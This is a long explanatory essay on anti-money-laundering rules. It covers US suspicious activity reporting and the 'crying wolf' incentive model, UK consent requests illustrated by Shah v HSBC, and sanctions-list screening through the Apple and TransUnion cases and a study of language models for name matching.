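The 4% follow-up rate is better understood as a minimum, because a bank learns of a follow-up only if an investigator contacts it, for example with a subpoena. Investigators can search FinCEN's database and read a report without telling the bank. In *Getting to Effectiveness*, its own account of the survey, the Bank Policy Institute acknowledged that "very little is known" about which reports are highly useful to law enforcement.

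The government could supply better figures, but it mostly hasn't collected them. The Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 called for data on how reports contribute to investigations and prosecutions. The GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that law enforcement agencies usually did not track how useful the reports were, which left FinCEN unable to give banks feedback. An analyst who reports the restaurant may never find out whether the owner was a launderer, and so cannot learn from the result.

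### Crying wolf

*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, a 2007 International Monetary Fund working paper by the economist Előd Takáts, offers an explanation for why banks might file too many reports. In his model, a bank sees signs of how suspicious each transaction is, and the government relies on the bank's reports to choose what to investigate. The government fines the bank if it fails to report a transaction that turns out to be laundering. A moderate fine makes the bank watch its customers and report suspicious transactions. A very high fine leads to defensive reporting, in which the bank reports almost everything and the government can no longer tell which transactions the bank really suspected.

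A simplified version of the argument needs only two numbers. Let *r* be the bank's cost of filing a report and *F* the penalty it expects for each criminal payment it fails to report, allowing for the chance that nobody notices. If a payment has a probability *p* of being criminal, staying silent costs the bank *p* × *F* on average. It therefore saves money by reporting whenever

*p* > *r* / *F*.

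This threshold leaves out the harm that mistakes do to the honest customer and the investigator because the bank doesn't bear it, whereas the other threshold weighs the harm to everyone.

Suppose the bank's analysts sort the 20,880 alerts from the earlier example into three piles. The strong pile has 1,000 alerts, of which 600 are criminal. The middle pile has 4,880, of which 250 are criminal, and the weak pile has 15,000, of which 50 are criminal. Each report costs the bank $1,000, and investigators have time to check 1,000 reports. They cannot tell from a report which pile it came from.

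| Expected penalty per miss | Bank reports above | Reports filed | Criminal payments reported | Criminal payments found in 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 600 | 600 |
| $100,000 | 1% | 5,880 | 850 | about 145 |
| $1,000,000 | 0.1% | 20,880 | 900 | about 43 |

The highest penalty produces the most complete set of reports, but investigators find the fewest criminals. Takáts suggested lower fines and a fee for each report. In this example, a fee of $9,000 would raise the cost of reporting to $10,000 and restore the 10% threshold even with a $100,000 penalty. But fines can't fall to zero, because a bank also needs a reason to check its customers.

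American banks appear to face this kind of pressure. The GAO found that supervisors cited about 23% of banks for violations of the Bank Secrecy Act each year from 2015 to 2018, though few of these violations involved weaknesses in a bank's whole compliance program. Baer told the Senate that "draconian" consequences for missteps were also driving banks out of regions and businesses that regulators considered risky. Takáts thought the American evidence was consistent with his model. But more fraud or better detection would also increase the number of reports, so the growth in filings does not prove that this pressure caused it.

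The model's weakest assumption is that investigators must sort through all the reports to find the useful ones. A detective who already suspects the restaurant owner can search FinCEN's database by name and ignore the other 20,879 reports. Even a weak report may help if it mentions an account the detective did not know about. The model is therefore more convincing when reports are used to find new leads than when they are used as a searchable archive, and much of the dispute over the system's value is about which of these purposes it should serve.

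### Is the system effective?

The policy researcher Ronald Pol is among the harshest critics of anti-money-laundering rules. In a 2020 article, he asked whether anti-money-laundering was "the world's least effective policy experiment" and estimated that it had an impact of less than 0.1% on criminal finances worldwide. He also calculated that compliance cost more than a hundred times what authorities recovered from criminals.

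Both estimates depend on global totals that nobody can measure well, particularly the amount that criminals earn. Recovered money is also an incomplete measure of success. If bank records help convict a trafficker who has already spent the proceeds, the case adds nothing to Pol's total. The total also leaves out frauds that people abandon because they have no safe way to collect the money. Still, even large errors in the estimates would leave a wide gap between costs and recoveries, and defenders of the system have to show that its other benefits make up the difference.

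The evidence that the reports are useful comes mainly from investigations. The IRS (2026) reported that its criminal investigators searched the reports in 94% of their cases in fiscal 2025, and that almost 89% of investigations had at least one report linked to the main subject. From 2023 to 2025, cases that used the reports had a 98% conviction rate. According to FinCEN, the FBI counted 2,795 convicted people in 2025 whom it could link to reports.

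None of these figures shows what would have happened without the reports. Federal prosecutors win most of the cases they bring, and a search may turn up nothing new. Cash reports are also common among people who run cash businesses, whether or not they are criminals, and the IRS gives no comparison with similar people it did not investigate. The share of IRS investigations that originated from a report, 11.7%, is more informative. About nine in ten of those investigations began with a suspicious activity report, which is roughly one in ten of all IRS investigations.

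FinCEN's own survey is weaker evidence. About 1,400 users of its database responded, and 91% of those who search it called the results valuable for detecting and deterring illicit activity. FinCEN cautions that low response rates may limit the survey's usefulness. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that investigators will naturally value having more information, and compared them to people who call a subsidy they receive beneficial. It also argued that the government should have had to get a warrant for each of the 63.9 million searches of the data that year.

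The two sides often use different denominators. Law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's portal to open about 5.4% of cash reports from 2014 through 2023, according to GAO figures in RegReport's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024). Yet in 67% of the investigations that the IRS opened in 2025, the main subject had a cash report. Both figures can be true because there are millions of reports and far fewer investigations.

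An archive of this kind can be useful, much as most security camera footage is worthless until there is a burglary. But the reporting rule has a different justification, which is that banks should identify suspicious customers. A bank that reports honest customers because the record might be useful one day is no longer using the judgment the rule requires.

On December 3, 2026, Appel reported in *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals* that FATF and two other international bodies had found that the United States was falling short in combating money laundering and terrorist financing. Their evaluation (FATF 2026) covers the system as it stood during a visit in March 2026, before the latest reform proposals.

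### Attempts to get fewer and better reports

US agencies have tried to reduce the number of low-value reports by telling banks that the law requires less than they think. In their October 2025 answers, FinCEN and the banking regulators wrote that a bank does not have to file a report just because transactions are near the $10,000 threshold. The bank must also know, suspect or have reason to suspect that the customer is trying to avoid the cash report. The restaurant's three deposits therefore justify an analyst's attention, but the bank has to file only if something else, such as the owner's question about the threshold, suggests evasion.

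The agencies also wrote that banks need not document a decision *not* to report. If a bank chooses to keep a record, a short statement is usually enough. This matters because a bank that expects an examiner to question every closed alert may find it easier to file a report.

In a third answer, the agencies said that banks have no duty to carry out a separate review of customers they have already reported, and may rely on their ordinary monitoring. In 2000 FinCEN had suggested that banks file a new report at least every 90 days if the suspicious activity continued, and over time banks came to treat this as a duty to carry out such reviews.

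In FinCEN's announcement, Treasury official John Hurley said the aim was to "de-prioritize low-value activity". But the answers did not change any rule, and a compliance officer could already have read the law this way. The history of the 90-day suggestion shows why clarification may have limited effect. Banks treated that advice as an obligation because doing more seemed safer than doing less. They may keep writing notes for the same reason, since the notes could help them defend closing an alert if the customer later turns out to be a criminal.

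In April 2026, FinCEN went further and proposed a rule (FinCEN 2026) that would change how supervisors judge a bank's anti-money-laundering program. According to FinCEN's summary, banks could move resources from low-risk to high-risk customers, and supervisors would look at effectiveness instead of "mere technical compliance". The law firm Sidley explains in *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities* (2026) that the proposal separates establishing a program from carrying it out. Once a bank has properly established a program, supervisors could take certain actions only over "significant or systemic" failures to carry it out, and they would have to consult FinCEN first.

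In Takáts's model, the proposal would lower the expected penalty for missing a single suspicious customer, while a bank that neglected its monitoring altogether would still face a large one. That is sensible, but the proposal concerns programs and does not alter the duty to report on reasonable suspicion. A compliance officer also can't know in advance whether an examiner will regard ten missed reports as isolated or systemic. And heavy penalties continue. In October 2026, Meizlish reported in *Bank of America Hit With Historic $1.2 Billion Fine* that one of the country's largest banks had been penalized for failures to control illicit finance.

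Judging effectiveness also requires knowing which reports were useful, which law enforcement agencies have usually failed to track. In March 2025, the IRS began a program to give banks feedback on their reports. Without much more feedback, examiners may fall back on what they can easily count, such as alerts and filing dates.

The proposal was not yet in force in late October 2026. FinCEN took comments until June 9. The Federal Reserve, which had not joined the other banking regulators in April, published a matching proposal in July. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly (2026 Q3)* (2026) still described both as proposals on October 26.

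AI is making reports easier to write. The Decoder's *Australia's financial regulator warns banks against flooding it*, from around the end of 2025, says officials from AUSTRAC, Australia's financial intelligence unit and anti-money-laundering regulator, met several banks to urge more care in using AI to produce reports. They also reportedly reprimanded one major bank in private. Katie Miller, AUSTRAC's deputy chief executive, did not want a flood of "low-quality" reports with plenty of data but little intelligence. She warned that banks might be filing large numbers of reports simply to avoid penalties.

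Her concern follows from the same formula, because lowering the cost of reporting has the same effect on the threshold as raising the penalty. If AI cuts the cost of a report from $1,000 to $100 while the expected penalty stays at $100,000, the bank's threshold falls from 1% to 0.1%. In the example, the bank would then report all 20,880 alerts instead of 5,880. The reports might also become harder to sort, since a language model can write a fluent narrative about a weak alert as easily as about a strong one. The expense of an analyst's 21 hours of work gives the bank a reason not to file on a customer it doesn't really suspect.

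AUSTRAC has the opposite complaint about wealth managers. In *Unacceptable blind spot*, published in April 2026, it said that 98% of these businesses filed no reports in 2025, and that three businesses filed nearly two-thirds of the sector's total. Its chief executive, Brendan Thomas, thought many wealth managers lacked adequate systems to identify high-risk customers. AI could help such firms decide which customers an analyst should look at, without having to write any reports.

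## Pausing a payment until the state agrees: Shah v HSBC

Unlike an American bank, a British bank that suspects a payment involves criminal money has to stop it and ask the state for permission, usually without telling the customer why.

### How the pause works

Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, it is an offense to transfer or possess criminal property, or to help someone else keep or use it. Money counts as criminal property only if it comes from crime and the person handling it knows or suspects that it does. A bank that suspects a customer can rarely trace the money to its source, so it can't tell whether making the payment would be an offense. If the bank first reports its suspicion and obtains the state's consent, it has a defense even if the money did come from crime.

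Bank employees pass their suspicions to a nominated officer, who decides whether to send a request to the National Crime Agency (NCA), which houses the UK's financial intelligence unit. Suppose the nominated officer at a Leeds bank sends one on a Monday about a restaurant's £9,500 payment to a supplier.

1. The bank reports its suspicion and holds the payment.
2. The NCA has seven working days to answer, starting on Tuesday. If the bank has heard nothing by the end of Wednesday of the following week, silence counts as consent.
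3. If the NCA refuses on that Wednesday, a 31-day freeze begins the same day. The police can use this time to investigate and to ask a court for an order over the money.
4. If the 31 days pass without a court order, the bank may pay. Since 2017 judges have been able to extend the freeze, by up to 31 days at a time and 186 days in total.

The restaurant can therefore wait about 40 days before a judge looks at the case, and more than seven months in total if courts keep extending the freeze. The consent covers only the payment the bank asked about, so the restaurant's next payment may need a new request.

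### Four delayed transfers

In July 2006 Jayesh Shah, a businessman based in Zimbabwe, moved about $28 million from Crédit Agricole in Geneva to HSBC's private bank in London, where he had been a customer since 2002. He told his account manager that someone was trying to get into the Swiss account and that he would soon want to move the money back. When he asked for the transfer in September, HSBC refused, saying it was "complying with its UK statutory obligations". According to the High Court's judgment in *Shah & Anor v HSBC Private Bank (UK) Ltd* (2012), the bank had asked the Serious Organised Crime Agency, the NCA's predecessor, for consent to the transfer, and it did the same with three later payments.

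| Amount | Shah's instruction | Bank's request | Consent | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $28,807,432.88 | September 20, 2006 | September 21 | October 2 | October 3 |
| $7,282.50 | September 26, 2006 | September 28 | None; Shah canceled on September 29 | None |
| $8,904,910.65 | February 6, 2007 | February 7 | February 14 | February 15 |
| £457,956.66 | February 28, 2007 | February 28 | March 2 | March 5 |

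None of the completed transfers took more than 13 days. Shah said that holding up the smallest payment, $7,282.50, did the most damage. He owed the money to Kabra, a former employee in Zimbabwe, who threatened to sell some of Shah's goods when it did not arrive. Kabra also told the Zimbabwean police that Shah was suspected of money laundering in Britain. The police searched Shah's home and office on October 5, two days after HSBC released the $28.8 million.

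Zimbabwe's central bank then asked Shah to explain the British investigation, and he could not. Over the next few months it made him put his money into government securities and ended a loan agreement with one of his companies. In April 2007 it seized investments that it valued at $307.5 million, and in June it returned them without the interest. Inflation was so high that, by Shah's figures, lenders could earn 450% to 550% a year, so nine weeks' interest nearly equaled the sum seized. He sued HSBC for more than $300 million.

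### Proving a suspicion in court

HSBC relied on an earlier ruling that strongly favoured banks, *K Ltd v National Westminster Bank Plc & Ors* (2006). In that case, a company had agreed to buy mobile phones for £235,000, including tax, and sell them to a Swiss buyer, who paid from an account in the Netherlands Antilles. The company's bank, NatWest, refused to pay the supplier or discuss its reasons. The Court of Appeal declined to order the payment because a court should not make a bank do what the criminal law forbids. Lord Justice Longmore applied the *Da Silva* test of suspicion and thought it almost pointless to cross-examine the bank's staff, since any judge would probably believe an employee who claimed to have been suspicious. He thought Parliament had struck a "precise and workable balance", because most pauses ended within seven working days.

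HSBC argued that the same reasoning should defeat Shah's claim without a trial, and in 2009 a High Court judge agreed. The Court of Appeal overturned that decision in *Shah & Anor v HSBC Private Bank (UK) Ltd* (2010), with Longmore again writing the judgment. NatWest's customer had wanted an urgent order when an explanation could have warned a suspect, but Shah was suing for damages years later, when that danger had probably passed. A bank that ignores its customer's instructions needs a defense, and HSBC had offered only its solicitor's statement that several unnamed employees had suspected money laundering. The court held that Shah could make the bank prove that suspicion at trial.

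The trial would be narrow, however, because the *Da Silva* test does not require reasonable grounds. Shah could not argue that HSBC's suspicion was irrational, careless or mistaken. He had also argued that a suspicion generated by a computer program would not count, because no person would hold it. The Court of Appeal conceded that the position "may be less clear in theory", but found it almost impossible to imagine a report with no human input. That was a safe assumption in 2010, but a bank could now let an AI agent screen payments, write the request and send it. If a customer sued over the delay, the bank might have no employee who could testify that they had been suspicious.

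Shah next asked for more of HSBC's internal documents. The Court of Appeal held that a bank must disclose enough to show that it was suspicious when it made its report, and suggested that HSBC had already done more than the law required (Clifford Chance, *Suspicious Minds*, 2011).

The main witness at the trial was Michael Wigley, the nominated officer. His office received about 10,000 internal reports a year from across HSBC's British businesses and sent about 4,500 of them to the authorities. He testified over six days and gave seven reasons for suspecting the $28 million. They included its size, Shah's connection with Zimbabwe and the money's quick return to the bank it had come from, which looked to him like layering.

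Some of these reasons proved weak. Wigley had found Shah's explanation for the transfer implausible, but he didn't know that the account manager had already checked it with Crédit Agricole. He accepted that if he had known, the movement of the money would not have suggested layering. He also admitted that his report to the authorities was very poorly worded. By then both sides accepted that Shah's money had not come from crime.

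Shah lost anyway, because the High Court accepted that Wigley's suspicion had been honest. Mr Justice Supperstone held that the contract contained an unwritten term allowing the bank to hold back a payment it suspected until it had consent. HSBC needed that term because transferring clean money is not an offense, so it could not defend the delay by saying that payment would have been illegal. He also found that Zimbabwe's central bank had acted mainly on its own earlier concerns about Shah. HSBC could not have foreseen the seizure, and Shah could probably have paid Kabra from other funds.

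The judge's findings about Zimbabwe limit what the case shows about the harm a pause can do, because Shah might have lost the money even if HSBC had paid Kabra on time. The case is better evidence of how one suspicion can delay other payments. When the account manager asked whether the $7,282.50 also needed approval, Wigley replied that it did, now that the bank had formed a suspicion. He told the court that the delays in February 2007 resulted solely from the first two reports. HSBC had no independent reason to suspect the $7,282.50, and the earlier consent had not removed the suspicion.

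### A stopped payment and no reason

Shah repeatedly asked HSBC what had happened, and the bank refused to tell him. Its staff risked committing the offense of tipping off, which now carries up to two years in prison. A person in a regulated business commits it by revealing that a report exists while knowing or suspecting that this is likely to prejudice an investigation. A separate offense covers other disclosures likely to prejudice an investigation that is under way or about to start.

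In November 2006 Shah asked for a letter to show the Zimbabwean central bank, stating that the British authorities had investigated and cleared him. By his account, an HSBC manager told him he had been cleared but refused to put it in writing. The High Court held that the bank did not even have to tell him which agency it had reported to. Banks often don't know whether the police are investigating, or whom. Even an innocent customer's account may lead investigators to someone else, so telling that customer about a report can still do harm.

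The Metropolitan Police were investigating the source of Shah's money. In March 2007 a detective reported insufficient grounds to go further. In June the Serious Organised Crime Agency told Shah's solicitors that it had never conducted a criminal investigation into him. The judge called this misleading because another force had been investigating him. Zimbabwe's central bank agreed to release Shah's investments ten days after the letter.

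The tipping-off rule works imperfectly when the bank has stopped a payment, because customers notice that their money has not arrived. By early November Shah had read the Proceeds of Crime Act and worked out that HSBC had probably reported him. Gary Walters, the detective in charge of the investigation, testified that he had known delaying the $28 million would alert people. The police therefore could not easily hold the money without revealing their interest in it.

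### When a court will order the payment

A customer who cannot wait for the deadlines can ask a court to intervene. In October 2015 the Royal Bank of Scotland froze the main accounts of a currency and payments firm, which the courts called N. The bank suspected some of N's clients were investment fraudsters and that their money had mixed with other funds. English law can treat a whole sum as criminal property if even a small part of it comes from crime. N's solicitor said the accounts held about £22.8 million of client money and that the firm might fail within days.

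The bank had obtained consent only to return the money to N when it closed the accounts, but N needed the bank to pay specific third parties. A High Court judge ordered the bank to make those payments and declared that it would commit no crime by doing so.

In *The National Crime Agency v N and Royal Bank of Scotland plc* (2017), the Court of Appeal held that the first judge should not have made the orders. The money had already gone, but the NCA appealed to avoid a precedent. The appeal judges held that courts can still intervene but should ordinarily not interfere with the seven-day and 31-day periods, and gave demonstrable bad faith by the bank as a possible exception. They also rejected the first judge's view that the NCA's consent meant it had no evidence of crime. The agency can have many reasons to consent, and it has said publicly that consent does not mean the funds are clean.

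This leaves very few customers with a chance of a court order. A bank can usually say that it risks prosecution if it pays, and the tipping-off rules may prevent it from showing the judge why. Customers can more realistically hope for a quick answer from the NCA. The agency told the Court of Appeal that it can sometimes respond within hours, and it had consented within four hours of learning that N's case was urgent. But the bank hadn't mentioned the urgency in its request, and a customer who doesn't know about a request can't tell the agency that it is urgent.

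### What the refusals show

The UK received 866,616 suspicious activity reports in the year to March 2025, according to CILEx Regulation's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2025* (2026). Decisions on consent requests took 2.8 days on average, and the authorities denied suspects a record £382.6 million through those requests. That total includes money that courts have frozen only temporarily, so the state may not keep all of it.

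The National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report Annexes* show 57,666 consent requests, or about one for every 15 reports. Banks sent just under half of the requests. Solicitors (almost 1,300) and universities (218) also sent requests, because the laundering offenses apply to everyone who handles criminal property.

Refusals are uncommon. The National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report 2024* (2024) counts 2,881 refusals among 57,081 requests in the year to March 2024, or about 5%. Refusals rose again the next year, according to the headline findings in Neopay's *UKFIU Annual Report shows Denied DAML Requests up 59%*. The 59% in that title is the increase in the amount of money denied, not in the number of refusals.

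The refusal rate was 5%, but some of the other 95% of payments may still have been criminal. A bank has to ask for consent if it sees a more than fanciful possibility of crime. The NCA also has to consider whether the police have the investigators and evidence to act, and it may consent because a delay would warn the suspect. In the year to March 2024, the authorities froze or recovered £32.2 million in cases where the NCA had granted consent and knew of no earlier investigation.

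Refusals don't prove that the banks were right, either. The National Crime Agency later granted 906 of the 2,881 requests it had refused. It had reversed only 72 refusals the year before, and it attributes the rise mainly to police using the 31-day freeze to investigate. Action against the money followed in 1,797 cases, about 3% of all requests. Over two years, the police needed court extensions of the freeze in only 182 of the cases in which they acted against money.

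In January 2023, the limit for payments without consent rose to £1,000. Requests fell by 23% between the year to March 2023 and the following year, but refusals rose by 44%, so the small requests that disappeared had probably produced few refusals. This is better evidence that banks had been asking too often, or that the law had been making them do so. The agency says it also became better at choosing cases, so the higher limit may not explain the increase in refusals.

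The delay to customers is easier to estimate. At that year's average of 3.11 days, 100 requests held up payments for a combined 311 days, not counting the longer freezes after refusals. About three of those requests led to action against the money. Whether the delays are justified depends on how much harm a few days' wait does. It may hardly matter to someone moving savings between accounts, but it could put a firm like N out of business.

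### Pausing or proceeding

Report-and-proceed spares the customer this delay. If Shah had held his money in New York, his bank could have sent the $28 million to Geneva and filed a report within 30 days. Kabra would probably have received his $7,282.50 on time. But if the money had been criminal, it could have left the country before anyone in government read the report. Consent-before-proceeding gives the police a chance to stop criminal money, but it also harms customers whose money is clean. In *Squirrell v National Westminster Bank* (2005), which the Court of Appeal quoted in N's case, Mr Justice Laddie observed that an innocent customer would get no compensation. The freeze could also leave the customer without the money to hire a lawyer.

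In the United States the bank usually decides whether to pay. Because reporting a suspicion is no defense to laundering, the bank may prefer to close the account. But investigators who want to watch where the money goes sometimes ask the bank to keep it open. FinCEN's 2007 guidance tells banks to get such requests in writing, with an end date no more than six months away, and leaves the final decision to the bank. The Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 protects banks from penalties under the reporting laws when they comply with properly made requests, but it does not permit them to launder money.

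The British state decides whether a suspected payment may go ahead, but it does not make the bank keep the customer. About five weeks after HSBC received consent for the $28 million, it gave Shah notice that it would close his accounts. The Royal Bank of Scotland ended its relationship with N the day after the NCA allowed it to return the firm's money. A pause therefore protects the bank legally for one payment but does not necessarily make it more willing to serve the customer.

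A pause also keeps the money within reach, so a court can freeze it and perhaps return it to victims. If the payment goes through, investigators may lose the money but learn who receives it, and the customer has no missing payment to worry about. British investigators can allow the payment by consenting, as they did with Shah. American investigators can also ask a court to seize money, but the bank's report may reach them only after the payment has left.

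This choice makes the British system more demanding for the government. American reports can sit in a database until an investigator searches for a name, while the NCA has to deal with about 230 consent requests every working day, each with a deadline. If American businesses requested consent for the same share of their 4.8 million annual reports as British businesses do, FinCEN would receive about 320,000 requests a year, or almost 1,300 every working day.

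In Britain, the payment goes ahead if the agency doesn't reply in time, so an overloaded agency may let criminal money through. If silence meant refusal, a backlog would leave honest customers waiting until someone reached their case.

An AI agent that paused the restaurant's payment would similarly need someone with the authority to answer, a deadline, and a rule for what happens if no answer comes. The restaurant owner could not approve the payment, because the owner is under suspicion. The company that runs the agent could answer quickly, but it would not have police intelligence or the power to grant a defense to a money laundering charge. Without an authority that could grant that defense, the agent's pause would amount to an indefinite refusal.

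## Liability without knowledge: sanctions lists, Apple's missed match and a wrongly flagged car buyer

A bank deciding whether to report or pause a payment has to judge how suspicious the payment is. Sanctions law mostly removes that judgment. If the restaurant's supplier is on a sanctions list, the bank is not allowed to pay the supplier, even if the restaurant earned every dollar honestly. An American bank can owe a penalty for paying even if nobody there knew the supplier was listed.

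The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the Treasury, publishes the main US list, which anyone can download. It includes terrorists, drug traffickers and officials of hostile governments, along with many of their companies and ships. Americans may not deal in property in which a listed person has an interest, and the ban applies to schools, car dealers and software companies as well as banks.

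### From a list to a frozen payment

Before the bank pays the supplier, its software compares the supplier's name with every name on the list and gives each pair a similarity score, usually from 0 to 100. If a score reaches the bank's cut-off, the software holds the payment and an employee compares other details, such as the address or date of birth. As in transaction monitoring, most of these alerts are false because true cases are rare. Very few of a bank's customers are on the list.

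If the match is real, the bank must block the payment and hold the money in a frozen account, where neither the restaurant nor the supplier can reach it. Under the *Reporting, Procedures and Penalties Regulations*, the bank must tell OFAC within 10 business days and report the money again every year while it holds it. If the bank blocks someone's money by mistake, that person can ask OFAC to release it by sending identification and an explanation. Unlike the British consent rules, the American rule sets no deadline for OFAC to answer.

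*Sanctions List Search Tool* describes OFAC's free tool for searching its lists. The tool used one formula to measure how many characters two names share and in what order, and another to measure whether they sound alike. OFAC declined to recommend a cut-off for a match and told users to choose their own according to their risks. It can still fault a company for its choice of software. *OFAC Lists FAQ 892*, a commentary on a later upgrade of the tool, notes that OFAC counted "weak algorithms" against the payments company Payoneer.

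Checking names is not enough, because the ban also covers companies that listed persons together own at least half of. If one listed person owns 30% of the supplier and another owns 20%, the supplier is blocked even if its own name is not on the list. Indirect ownership also counts, so the supplier is blocked if a listed person owns half of a company that owns half of the supplier. The British rule covers a company if a listed person owns more than half of it or controls it.

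### The company Apple missed

In February 2015 OFAC listed SIS, a Slovenian company that sold apps through Apple's App Store, and its majority owner, Savo Stjepanovic, as part of a steroid trafficking network. Apple screened its app developers against the new names the same day, but its software failed to match "SIS DOO" in Apple's records with "SIS d.o.o." on the list, according to OFAC's *Enforcement Information for November 25, 2019* (2019). The suffix is the Slovenian equivalent of "Ltd". The document also prints the list entry as "SIS D.O.O.", so the periods may have caused the mismatch rather than the capitals.

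Apple had other chances to notice. Its records contained the address that OFAC had published for SIS, as well as Stjepanovic's full name. But he was listed as an account administrator, and Apple screened only the people it classed as developers. In April 2015 Apple helped SIS transfer some of its apps to a company set up days after the listing. A third company took over the remaining apps in September and replaced SIS's bank details with its owner's.

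Apple improved its software and found SIS in February 2017. It stopped payments on the SIS account at once but kept paying the second company for months. In total it made 47 payments connected with the blocked apps and collected $1,152,868 from customers who downloaded them. Apple reported itself to OFAC and settled for $466,912.

OFAC accused Apple of "reckless disregard" for the sanctions rules because the violations had gone on for so long and several safeguards had failed. It did not claim that Apple had known about the listing before 2017, and liability did not require such knowledge. The ban applied even if the apps were harmless, because it depends on who receives the money, not how they earned it.

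### The car buyer who was on no list

In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car at a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California. The dealer ran a credit check through the credit bureau TransUnion. According to Insurance Journal (2021), the credit report included a warning that his name appeared to partially match two names on the OFAC list. The dealer told him he could not buy on credit because he was on a "terrorist list", according to a news report republished by the Constitutional Accountability Center. His wife bought the car in her own name.

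TransUnion's software had compared only first and last names, according to the law firm Nixon Peabody's *Son of Spokeo* (2021). A date of birth or middle initial could have ruled out many people who merely shared a name with someone on the list. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people whose files had received such alerts within about seven months. A jury awarded them about $60 million, or more than $7,000 each, and an appeals court reduced the total to $40 million.

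In June 2021 the Supreme Court overturned that award by five votes to four. According to SCOTUSblog's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*, the Court held that only people who had suffered concrete harm could sue for damages in federal court. TransUnion had sent businesses reports containing the alert about 1,853 members of the group, including Ramirez, and those members could sue. The other 6,332 had the same false alert in their files, but no business had seen it. The majority held that they could not sue for damages over a risk that had not come about, even though any of them might have had the same trouble as Ramirez the next time they applied for credit.

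The two cases show that the law punishes a missed match more readily than a false one. OFAC could penalize Apple for missing a match without proving that Apple was careless. To win the kind of damages he sought, Ramirez had to prove that TransUnion had willfully failed to follow reasonable procedures to keep its reports accurate. After the Supreme Court's ruling, someone in his position must also show that the error caused real harm. A company choosing a cut-off therefore has more reason to worry about missing a listed person than about flagging an honest one.

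### Moving the cut-off

A simple way to compare two names is to count the single-character changes needed to turn one into the other, then divide by the length of the longer name. Changing "NPC International" to "NVC International" takes one change in 17 characters, so the names are 16/17 alike, for a score of 94. The pairs below come from *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025), a Federal Reserve staff paper that used invented variations on listed names. The scores come from the formula above.

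| Name on the list | Name on the payment | Same company? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPC International | NVC International | No | 94 |
| Mellat Insurance Company | Mellot Insurance Corp. | No | 79 |
| Havin Bank Limited | Havin Bank Ltd | Yes | 78 |
| Mellat Insurance Company | Mellat Ins. Co. | Yes | 54 |
| Havin Bank Limited | Haven Banking Co. | No | 50 |
| NPC International | N.P.C. Int'l | Yes | 29 |

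With a cut-off of 90, the bank would hold one innocent payment and miss all three listed companies. At 75, it would catch one listed company but hold two innocent payments. At 50, it would catch two listed companies and hold all three innocent payments. The bank would have to set the cut-off below 30 to catch "N.P.C. Int'l", and many unrelated names would also match at that level.

Banks can match names more accurately by removing punctuation and writing out abbreviations before they compare them. All three listed companies would then score 100, and "SIS DOO" would match "SIS d.o.o." exactly. But this does not help with a Russian or Arabic name that people spell in several ways in the Latin alphabet, and "NVC International" would still score 94.

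Allen and Hatfield compared such methods with language models from 2024 and 2025 on 2,756 pairs of names and addresses. Raising the cut-off from 80 to 95 reduced the older methods' false alarms but made them miss many more true matches. The larger language models gave 92% fewer false alarms than the best older method and found 11% more true matches. They also scored most pairs close to 0 or 100, so the choice of cut-off hardly mattered. However, they took about three minutes on average for 400 comparisons that the older methods finished in seven milliseconds. Allen and Hatfield suggest using them only for pairs that a simpler method cannot settle, which cut the time by 45% without reducing accuracy.

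Half of the pairs in this test were true matches, which makes alerts look far more reliable than they would be at a bank. The sample also left out people's names and covered only ten countries, all in western Europe or mainly English-speaking. A language model that recognized Slovenian company suffixes could have helped Apple. A model comparing only names could have done little for Ramirez, because TransUnion's main mistake was ignoring the other facts about him.

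### What the government has to prove

To impose a civil sanctions penalty, OFAC has to show that a company under US jurisdiction dealt with a listed person or with property in which that person had an interest, and that no license or exemption allowed it. It generally does not have to show that the company knew or should have known about the violation. A sanctions rule that CustomsMobile reproduces also allows criminal punishment of up to 20 years in prison, but only for someone who acts "willfully".

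Until June 2022, Britain's Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation could impose a civil penalty only by showing that a company knew, or had reasonable cause to suspect, that it was breaching financial sanctions. Parliament removed that requirement in the Economic Crime (Transparency and Enforcement) Act 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. British prosecutors must still prove knowledge or reasonable cause to suspect for the criminal offense.

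The two main money laundering offenses in the 1986 act, sections 1956 and 1957 of the federal criminal code, both depend on knowledge.

| | Civil sanctions penalty | Section 1957 | Section 1956(a)(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | Dealing with a listed person or their property | A transaction of more than $10,000 in criminal proceeds, through a bank or similar business | A financial transaction in criminal proceeds, of any size |
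| Source of the money | Irrelevant | One of the listed crimes | One of the listed crimes |
| Knowledge | None | That the money came from a crime | That the money came from a crime |
| Further purpose or knowledge | None | None | Intent to promote further crime or evade tax, or knowledge that the transaction is meant to hide the money or avoid a reporting rule |

Section 1957 requires none of the four additional intents that the Department of Justice's *2101. Money Laundering Overview* lists for section 1956. A car dealer who deposits $15,000 he knows is drug money can be guilty even if the sale was otherwise ordinary. The Ninth Circuit's *18.7 Money Laundering (18 U.S.C. § 1957)*, a model jury instruction, requires proof of each element beyond a reasonable doubt. Under both sections, prosecutors can prove knowledge through willful blindness.

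Suppose a bank sends a customer's $30,000 to a furniture importer and suspects nothing. If the importer is on the sanctions list under a slightly different spelling, the bank is liable for a civil penalty. If the importer is not listed but the money came from drug sales, the bank has committed neither laundering offense, because nobody at the bank knew that.

### How OFAC softens the rule

What a company knew still affects how much it pays. OFAC first decides whether a case is "egregious", or particularly serious, giving most weight to whether the company acted willfully or recklessly and how aware it was of its conduct. Then it considers whether the company reported itself before any government agency found out. These two findings set the starting amount for the penalty, shown here for a single $60,000 payment under the statute behind most US sanctions programs.

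| | Company reported itself | OFAC found out another way |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | Half the value of the payment: $30,000 | An amount from a fixed scale: $100,000 |
| Egregious | Half the legal maximum: $188,850 | The legal maximum: $377,700 |

The penalty for the same payment can therefore start at $30,000 or at more than twelve times as much. OFAC can then adjust the figure for factors such as cooperation or a first violation. It can also send a warning letter or take no action. Apple's case was in the category with the lowest penalties, so its penalty started at $576,434, half of what Apple had collected from customers. The legal maximum was about $74.3 million.

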